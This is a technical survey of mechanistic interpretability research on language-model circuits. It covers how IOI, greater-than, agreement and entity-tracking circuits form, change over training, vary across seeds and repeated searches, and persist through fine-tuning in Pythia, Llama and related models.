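| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he" over "she" | 70 |
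| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Endings above 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are" over "is" | 200 |

They measured performance in every model, but searched for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance with at most 5% of its edges. Circuits found before a model has learned the task mean little, since there is hardly any performance to reproduce.

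All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not make a model learn sooner. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest improved at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model.

The timing of head formation may explain this ceiling. Tigges and colleagues scored every head in each circuit on how strongly it showed behaviours such as name moving and induction, then summed the scores at each checkpoint. Name-mover behaviour appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' results. If larger models don't form the necessary heads earlier, they can't learn the task earlier.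 However, the only evidence for this explanation is a match in timing, which the shared training data could also explain.

### Heads that drop out and heads that take over

Performance stayed level after the models had learned the tasks, but the total score for some kinds of head later fell. To find out why, Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the greater-than task. Head 5.9 lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. Heads keep their numbers within a run, so these are real changes in which heads perform each function.

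It isn't clear how the network keeps its performance steady while this happens. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, such as the compensation by backup name movers in GPT-2 small, plays a part, but they did not test the idea.

The set of induction heads also changes during training. Xu found the same five heads before and after a switch of training data, but over only about half a billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the first induction heads to form with those at the end of training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets was 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29, which means that only about a third of the heads found at either time were found at both. In OLMo 1B, new heads joined the early ones. In the other two models, some early heads also dropped out. The figures depend on how strongly a head must attend to the right position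 to count as an induction head, but the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 over a wide range of cut-offs.

All of these cases come from one run of each model, so the turnover might be specific to those runs. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested this for subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one run of Pythia 1B. Given "The key to the cabinet", the model has to detect that "key" is singular, carry that information to the end of the phrase and give "is" a higher probability than "are". All ten seeds had learned this by step 2,000, when their median accuracy was 96.9%, and the median at the end of training was 91.7%. But the set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and step 143,000 in all eleven runs. In these models, the important heads therefore regularly change during training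 while performance stays steady.

In Pythia 1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 at first carried nearly all of the information about number. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. Yao and colleagues also looked at single neurons in the MLP layers and found that the important neurons changed less than the important heads. The 21 neurons that mattered most at the subject noun at step 18,000 had all been in the larger set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. Over the same period, many of the number-detecting neurons that had passed information through head 15.7 came to pass it through 13.7.

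The circuits generally became smaller as well, levelling off about halfway through training. In two of the ten seeds, the circuits grew again late in training, at steps 83,000 and 123,000, exactly when the training loss of those runs suddenly jumped. A researcher could learn from these differences between seeds because they coincided with a known problem in training.

### Testing whether the procedure persists

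If heads come and go, the procedure might change with them. Tigges and colleagues tested this for IOI, the best understood of their four tasks. They first worked out the circuit in the finished Pythia-160M, following Wang and colleagues' method. They then measured at earlier checkpoints, and in larger models, how much of each step the expected kinds of head accounted for:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |\Delta_h|}{\sum_{h} |\Delta_h|}$$

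Here $\Delta_h$ is the change in logit difference when the experimenter patches the path from head $h$ to the receiver, and $K$ is the set of heads that pass the test for the expected role. The sum in the denominator runs over all heads that could affect the receiver. If four heads feed into the S-inhibition heads, with effects of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and only the first two behave like induction heads, the share is 0.75.

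The researchers computed three such shares, one for each step of the procedure. The first is how much of the direct effect on the logits comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word that has already appeared. The second is how much of the influence on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads, and the third is how much of the influence on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads. At every checkpoint, the researchers retested which heads qualified. For example, head 4.6 left $K$ when it stopped copying names, so the first share would have fallen unless other qualifying heads made up the loss.

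In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the first share stayed above 70% and the other two were generally above 50%. None of them shifted sharply when individual heads changed function. This is good evidence that the roles and the main connections between them persist even when different heads fill those roles, and it is the basis for distinguishing the algorithm from its components in this case.

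The test can confirm a procedure the researchers already have in mind, but it can't reveal a different one. Where a share is 60%, heads that fit no known category supply the other 40%, and what they do could change completely without changing the share. The requirement for the last step is also lenient, since a head counts if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average for the model and its attention looks right on inspection. The measurements start only once every kind of head is present, so they can't show whether a network begins with some other method and then replaces it.

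The shares are also relative, so the second would stay the same if the S-inhibition heads and everything else that feeds the name movers came to matter half as much. Tigges and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the known procedure continues to operate than that nothing else about the computation changes.

### From small models to larger ones

The same shares were high across the range of sizes, so the broad procedure carries over from Pythia-160M to a model about 17 times as large. However, the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads to mark the repeated name, whereas the larger models use both. The two kinds of head do the same job in this circuit, so the procedure still works without duplicate-token heads.

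Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word that appears earlier in the text and that the network already predicts strongly. They hurt performance on this task in GPT-2 small but help in the Pythia models, because the earlier layers give them different predictions to suppress. In GPT-2 small, where these heads are called negative name movers, the model already favours "Mary" by the time they act, so they push down the right answer. In the Pythia models, both names are strong candidates at that point, and the heads push down the one that occurs more often, which is "John".

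Whether GPT-2 small and Pythia share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both discard the repeated name and output the other, and both use S-inhibition heads to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. But Pythia's copy-suppression heads don't depend on its S-inhibition heads, so they give the model a second way to eliminate that name. Wang and colleagues did not find this second mechanism in GPT-2 small.

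Tigges and colleagues also compared all the heads and MLP layers in each circuit with those from earlier checkpoints, using Jaccard similarity smoothed over time. Larger models had higher similarity and fewer sudden drops, while the curves for the 70- and 160-million-parameter models were more erratic. The gendered-pronoun circuit could still change a good deal late in training. An unsmoothed comparison with the final circuit showed components entering and leaving at every checkpoint, although the overlap rose gradually.

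Some of the movement in these curves may come from the search itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated searches of the same network return different edges that serve the same function. The overlap also depends on how much of the network a circuit takes up. Two sets chosen at random, each containing a fraction $p$ of the parts, have an expected Jaccard similarity of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 when each set holds a tenth of the parts and 0.33 when each holds half. Larger models may therefore have more stable circuits, or their circuits may just cover a different share of the network.

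Circuits in larger models contained more nodes. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models spread a role over more heads of the same kind instead of having more specialised ones. However, these correlations come from only six model sizes. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than correlation does. Larger models also have more nodes overall, so a circuit can gain nodes and still make up a smaller fraction of the model.

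### One run per size and one family of models

Each Pythia size in this study was a single training run. When Pythia-160M lacks duplicate-token heads and Pythia-410M has them, the cause could be size or seed, and the study can't separate the two. Cost was a reason to train only one copy of each model, since *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. These include Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which can both do IOI, so researchers can now repeat the test of the algorithm across seeds. Yao and colleagues did something similar for subject-verb agreement, but they traced the whole route from subject to verb only in Pythia 1B.

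The tasks are also easy, since Tigges and colleagues chose ones that small models can learn. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of methods. When a sentence contains two names, there are few sensible ways to pick the right one.

Their other main caveat is that all their models belong to one family, with the same architecture and training setup. Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 small, had also done a preliminary test on the larger GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but some of them attended to neither name. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, made a wider comparison by running IOI on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu used attention patterns to pick candidates for each kind of head, removed each group, and recorded the change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

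| Model | Normal accuracy | Change without previous-token heads | Change without S-inhibition heads | Change without name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 points | −33 points | +7 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 points | −32 points | −17 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 points | +1 point | −18 points |

A different kind of head matters most in each model, but their circuits have more in common than the table suggests. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads did not change accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so they still help the correct name score higher. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now scored higher. Backup heads taking over could again explain the small gain from removing only the name movers in that model. S-inhibition therefore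 contributes in all three models, but the answer depends on it to different degrees.

The figures also warrant caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so the prompts or the scoring must differ considerably. Previous-token heads do general work in the early layers, so removing them may damage a model's processing of the whole sentence and not only the IOI circuit.

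*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) points to another difference between model families. Removing a single head eliminated at least 80% of IOI performance in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, while three sizes of Pythia required removing between two and five heads. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. But the two families also differ in training data and recipe. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is also in the first layer, where removing it could disrupt almost any task. The control removed a random head from the middle layers, so it doesn't rule this out.

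### Comparing numbers

Models may also share the intermediate variables they compute. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines such variables in a task where a model has to say which of two quantities with units is larger. To compare 3 kilometres with 500 metres, a model could convert both to a common scale, or it could track the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units separately. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers differ by log 3 − log 500, or about −2.2, and the units by log 1,000 − log 1, or 3. The sum is positive, so 3 kilometres is longer.

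The study applied distributed alignment search to see which variables a model uses. This method uses training to search for a set of directions in the network's activations that behaves like a proposed variable, such as the difference between the units. The experimenter then replaces the activation along those directions with its value from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes as the proposed procedure predicts. The proportion of correct predictions measures how well the procedure fits the model.

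When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the two differences fitted better than the converted quantities at every layer reported. The effect was strongest around the last token of the second unit, by which point the model has read all the input needed for the comparison. The converted quantities also fitted better than chance, so the model represents them to some extent.

The same broad pattern appeared in the other models tested and with other units and prompt wordings. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the differences Xu found between models on IOI. The tasks are different, and distributed alignment search looks for the variables a network computes without identifying the heads that compute them. Two models could compute the same variables with quite different circuits.

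## How much circuits vary when the same network is analysed again

Some of the turnover that Tigges and colleagues saw between Pythia's checkpoints may come from the circuit search rather than from training. To separate the two, a researcher has to know how much the result changes when the same network is analysed again.

Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 12 of them have 28 distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 12/28, or about 0.43. This is far above chance, because two random sets of 20 from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 0.01 edges on average. But a score of 0.43 isn't enough to show whether the circuits come from networks that work differently. If two analyses of the same network typically score 0.45, then two identical networks would also score about 0.43. If they typically score 0.9, which means sharing 19 edges out of 20, the networks probably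 differ.

Researchers can match edges by name only between checkpoints of the same training run. To compare seeds, they need another measure, such as the number of heads that perform each role, and that measure also needs a baseline.

### Repeated searches of one network

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the baseline in five Pythia models, using a pure copying task. The model sees a short sequence of tokens, then some unrelated ones, then the start of the first sequence again, and has to predict how it continues. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times on each model for each of these five conditions, sampling new tokens each time, which gave 75 circuits.

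| Model | Mean similarity, same band | Mean similarity, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia 1.4B, two searches within the same token-frequency band found circuits with a similarity of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. This gap is statistically reliable in every model, so token frequency does affect which edges the search selects, but repeating the search has a much larger effect. The low similarity between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

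The baseline is also lower in the larger models, partly because their circuits contain a smaller share of the network's edges (2.8% in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 31% in Pythia 70M). A similarity of 0.5 can therefore be low for one model and high for another. Tigges and colleagues found the opposite trend between checkpoints, but they compared heads and MLP layers instead of edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the edges that differ between circuits serve different functions. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on data from another search as on data from their own, with a ratio between the two accuracies of 0.990 to 1.017. The researchers then started with the edges found in every condition and added those found in only one. In Pythia 1.4B, the added edges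 raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges that specialised in rare tokens should have raised accuracy much more on rare tokens than on common ones.

One result is less consistent with the others. Circuits from the two rarer bands of Pythia 1.4B scored 92.1% on the more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, because its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry did not recur. To check that their tests can detect real specialisation, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests detected the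 difference. The tests could not detect specialisation within a component or at particular token positions, because the circuits don't distinguish those.

All these accuracies depend on corrupting every edge outside the circuit. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges shared by all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Under this looser test, an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect, and differences between circuits disappear because the test restores the edges that differ.

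### Why the searches disagree

The standard statistical method for estimating such variation is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each combination of model and task. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and the tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. The average similarity between two circuits was 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity exceeds 0.8.

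Similarity was higher when the researchers generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). They infer that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. However, it is odd that new datasets gave higher similarity than resampling, because a new dataset has its own sampling noise and should vary about as much as a resampled one of the same size. The averages also cover different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

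An edge's effect varies between prompts even when it is measured without approximation. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges of GPT-2 small one at a time, the standard deviation of a typical edge's effect across prompts was about half its average size. With EAP, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Choosing which edges to keep then magnifies small differences. An edge that ranks 500th in one sample and 501st in the next is in the first 500-edge circuit but not the second, even if its score has hardly changed.

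The discovery method's settings also affect which circuit is found. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit from one variant of EAP and the median circuit had 14 distinct edges between them and shared only one. But all the IOI circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. The result shows that circuits that match the model poorly vary a lot, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

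Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the noise to how EAP-IG averages gradients. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the signal along an edge may barely change for most of the way and then change quickly. EAP-IG gives every point on the path equal weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step:

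$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)$$

Here $x^k$ is the $k$-th blend between the two prompts, $a^k$ is the signal along the edge at that blend, and $M$ is the measure of behaviour. For example, suppose a path has two steps. The signal moves by 0.1 in the first, where the gradient is 10, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The behaviour changes by 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 1, by the average gradient, 5.5, giving a score of 5.5. It would rank this edge above one with a constant gradient and a true effect of 3. Wu and colleagues prove that when the edges' contributions to the output add up, CEAP always ranks edges in the order of their true effects, but EAP-IG does not always do so.

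CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia 2.8B, using four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped between sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Better scoring can therefore remove some of the variance.

Some of the variation comes from how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Circuits for the IOI and greater-than tasks also differed between templates. Averaging over a mixed dataset can hide these differences, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found such similar circuits with paraphrased prompts.

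Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can test every template, and that models use redundant algorithms for what people consider one task. The copying experiments show why low overlap is not enough to establish the second claim. Wu and colleagues do report one case with stronger evidence, in which patching a circuit taken from one prompt and meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt. This is only one case, but anyone comparing two networks should at least use the same templates for both.

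Large differences in faithfulness between prompts can be less serious than they look. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the difference between the network's clean and corrupted scores, which is close to zero for some prompts. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit misses the network's score by 0.2, its faithfulness is off by 20, even though the actual error is small. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme values mostly arose this way.

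### Overlap between examples of one task

Differences between prompts raise the question of whether a task has a common circuit at all. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts as the circuit for that example, $C_i$. The task circuit, $S_P$, consists of the parts that appear in at least $P$ per cent of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

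$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Two further measures depend on ablation. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the task circuit is removed than when random parts of the same number and kind are removed, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing the other five circuits one at a time lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

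| EAP-IG, $P$ = 50% | Heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers are thus consistent between examples but hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but vary between examples. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like those made of neurons. The features themselves also differ when the autoencoder is retrained.

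High reuse at the coarser level is less impressive than it looks, because any two circuits must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and its circuits contain 24 parts, nearly all of them MLP layers. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. Circuits for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP, which computes the gradient differently. Changing the method between studies can therefore alter a circuit more than changing the task.

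Li and Subramani also followed reuse through the training of OLMo 2 1B at ten checkpoints, eight from the main phase of about 4 trillion tokens and two from short final phases on curated data. They counted only parts that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and most of the drop came between 76 and 399 billion. For the rest of the main phase, it was 19 to 26% on IOI, 7 to 19% on addition and at most 15% on the other tasks.

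These figures measure overlap between examples at one checkpoint, not overlap between checkpoints. Reuse would be 100% at both 32 billion and 400 billion tokens if all examples shared one set of parts at the first checkpoint and an entirely different set at the second. For most of the main phase, the model's accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was near chance, and a network that has not learned a task may simply process all its prompts in the same generic way. The early peak in reuse is therefore not evidence that the model began with a reliable method and lost it. IOI is the clearest case, because reuse fell there too, even though a larger version of its circuit remained necessary from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main phase. Examples can therefore come to share fewer parts while the shared ones still matter.

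Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every edge instead of choosing which to keep, and compares two circuits by the correlation between their rankings of all the edges. Sun applied this method to Gemma 2 2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. The number of distinct circuits still depended on how high the correlation had to be for two circuits to count as the same. A threshold of 0.6 gave about five families of problems, such as those in which the first number is longer, while 0.4 gave one family and a threshold near 1 gave 64. Some of the differences between circuits probably reflect real differences in processing, since swapping a longer and a shorter number sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

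### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More data and better estimates could reduce the variation between searches, but not if several circuits are equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly.

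They next interpreted each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate that matched its activity. A network can build XOR from simpler gates in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or it could check for each input whether it alone is true. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also started from a proposed algorithm and searched for neurons that might carry it out, as distributed alignment search does. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network between them. Across networks trained from different seeds, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but never to near one.

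Language models differ from these networks in almost every way and cannot be searched exhaustively. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

One reply is that many of these explanations describe a single mechanism in too much detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, but also if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing individual circuits is ill-defined for this reason, and proposes comparing families of circuits that share an interpretation. Based on their copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly think that each search samples one circuit from an interchangeable class. They recommend running several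 searches and keeping the edges that most of them select.

The reply works well when circuits differ only in where they sit in the network. It is less convincing when one circuit supports two algorithms, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps. A coarser description can cover both, but one as coarse as "the network computes XOR" restates the behaviour without explaining it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* acknowledges a related trade-off: simplifying the interpretations leaves fewer to choose from, but more implementations fit each one, which makes equivalence harder to establish.

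Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. An explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets an engineer change it may be good enough, even if another would do as well. That is reasonable for someone working on one network, but comparing networks requires more care. A researcher may find one algorithm in the first network and a different one in the second, even though both algorithms fit both networks. To show that the networks differ, the researcher has to test each algorithm in each network and find that at least one algorithm fits only one network.

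## The entity-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as conversations or arithmetic problems. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit for entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which things in a text belong together, survives fine-tuning. They compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it.

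### How Llama-7B finds what is in a box

The model reads a list of seven objects, each in its own box, that begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q". The list is followed by "Box F contains the", and the right answer is "apple". Llama-7B gives the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice among the seven.

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, the method behind the original IOI circuit, and found 90 heads. They then dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, which left 72 in four groups:

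1. At the first "F", five structure-reader heads attend to the words of their own phrase, "The apple is in Box F".
2. At the second "F", 20 position-detector heads read what the structure readers wrote and extract where the phrase comes in the list.
3. At the last token, seven position-transmitter heads copy that position over from the second "F".
4. Also at the last token, 40 value-fetcher heads use the position in their queries. They attend to "apple" and raise its logit.

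The first three groups determine which position the value fetchers attend to, and the value fetchers read "apple" directly from that word's token. S-inhibition heads play a similar role in the IOI circuit by passing on a position that directs the name movers' attention. The total of 72 counts a head once for each position where it acts, so head 11.23, which belongs to three of the groups, counts three times.

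### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations shared by chatbot users. Goat-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. FLoat-7B had the same arithmetic training, but with all its weights free to change. Both arithmetic-tuned models are much better than Llama-7B at tracking entities, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to that task.

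In each model, the researchers kept the 72 Llama circuit heads active and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
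| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% at most. The original heads improved at the task, scoring seven points higher in Goat than in Llama. But the whole model gained 16 points, and the other nine points depend on heads outside the original circuit.

A new search in each of the two arithmetic-tuned models found a circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues describe these circuits as approximately containing the Llama circuit, and each includes 54 of that circuit's 72 heads. The Jaccard similarity is 54/193, or 0.28, but the maximum for circuits of these sizes is 72/175, or 0.41. Without repeated searches of Llama itself, it is hard to know whether the 18 missing heads stopped contributing or only fell below the search's cutoff.

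The researchers infer from the larger circuits that fine-tuning adds heads. But they started their searches from 200 candidates in the fine-tuned models and only 90 in Llama, which partly explains the difference in size. Goat's circuit also scored 77% when they ran it in Llama, higher than the full Llama model, so some of the heads that fine-tuning seemed to add were probably already useful before it. They attribute the high score to Goat's circuit leaving out other heads in Llama that work against the right answer.

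The circuits also omit some heads that can do the task. Without the 68 value fetchers in FLoat's circuit, the full model still answered 51% of prompts correctly, while the circuit alone fell to 8%.

### What the heads carry

Heads that still matter after fine-tuning could have a different function. To check, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, which starts from a list of things a head might carry. Each item (a desideratum) comes with a second prompt and a prediction of how patching in the heads' output from that prompt should change the answer if the heads carry that item. For example, the original prompt might put a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ask about Box X. The second prompt might put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C.

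| What the heads might carry | Box named in the second prompt's question | Predicted answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | B | Cup |
| The label of the box | Y | Pot |
| The position in the list | C | Cross |

In the last row, Box C is third in its list, so if the heads carry a position, the model should retrieve the third object in the original list, the cross.

There are too many combinations of heads to try them all, so the method learns which ones to patch. Each head gets a weight $W$ between 0 (patch it) and 1 (leave it alone), and gradient descent minimises

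$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum (1 - W)$$

where the target is the predicted answer and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The second term adds a cost for every patched head, so the method selects only heads that help to produce the predicted answer.

In Llama, this procedure selected all 40 value fetchers for the object. For the position, it selected five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors. The structure readers did not clearly match any of the three, so they are named only for where they attend. Patching the same heads in the fine-tuned models had the same kinds of effect, and the value fetchers delivered the right object more reliably. The extra heads in the Goat and FLoat circuits also had the same functions as the rest of their group. This is good evidence that the roles stay the same after fine-tuning, at least for the three groups whose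 role is known.

The meaning of "position" is less certain. The researchers varied the second prompt to see which changes disrupted the signal. Filler text at the start or end had little effect, but an extra box at the start of the list disrupted it. The researchers speculate that the model numbers the object-box pairs from the beginning. Even in the most favourable variation, the patched model gave the predicted answer only 38% of the time, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

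### Patching from one model into another

Goat's advantage could arise at any step of the circuit. To find where it arises, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same prompt, whereas ordinary activation patching runs one model on two prompts. They replaced the output of a head in Llama with that of the same head in Goat and checked whether Llama's accuracy rose.

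Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama to the level of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters also gave a substantial gain. The value fetchers come last and their output already contains the answer, so patching them also carries over anything Goat does better at earlier steps. The position transmitters come before the object is fetched, so their result is better evidence that fine-tuning improved the position signal the model uses to find the object.

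The experiment works only because the fine-tuned models started from Llama's weights. Head 21.3 in Goat is head 21.3 in Llama after more training, so Llama can still use its output. The results therefore show continuity along one training history, much like a comparison of Pythia checkpoints in which the roles also persisted although the heads filling them changed. The three fine-tuned models can't show whether Llama trained from a new seed would develop the same circuit, because they all descend from the same run.

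A test across seeds may be practical with small models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, compared models with 48 people on natural stories and found human-level entity tracking at 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* includes models of that size trained with ten different seeds. However, the study compared only behaviour, so a small model that tracks entities well might not use the circuit found in Llama.

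### Fine-tuning on the task itself

None of the three Llama versions was trained on the box task. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on IOI sentences. The logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data, and to 26.8 after 100. Most of the increase came from the original heads. New heads contributed 2.2 after three passes and only 0.4 after 100.

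The heads that joined the circuit during fine-tuning took on roles that already existed in it. One of them, head 10.10, changed from a backup name mover to a regular one. Negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they lower the logit of the right answer. When Chhabra and colleagues patched only the attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the heads performed better, so part of the gain comes from where they attend, not just what they copy.

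They then tried to damage the circuit by fine-tuning on sentences that ended in a random name. After three passes, the model still preferred "Mary" in the John and Mary prompt, but its logit was only 0.3 higher than the logit for "Elizabeth", a name not in the prompt. The main change was that the name movers had lost their ability to copy. Retraining on correct sentences soon restored the original mechanism.

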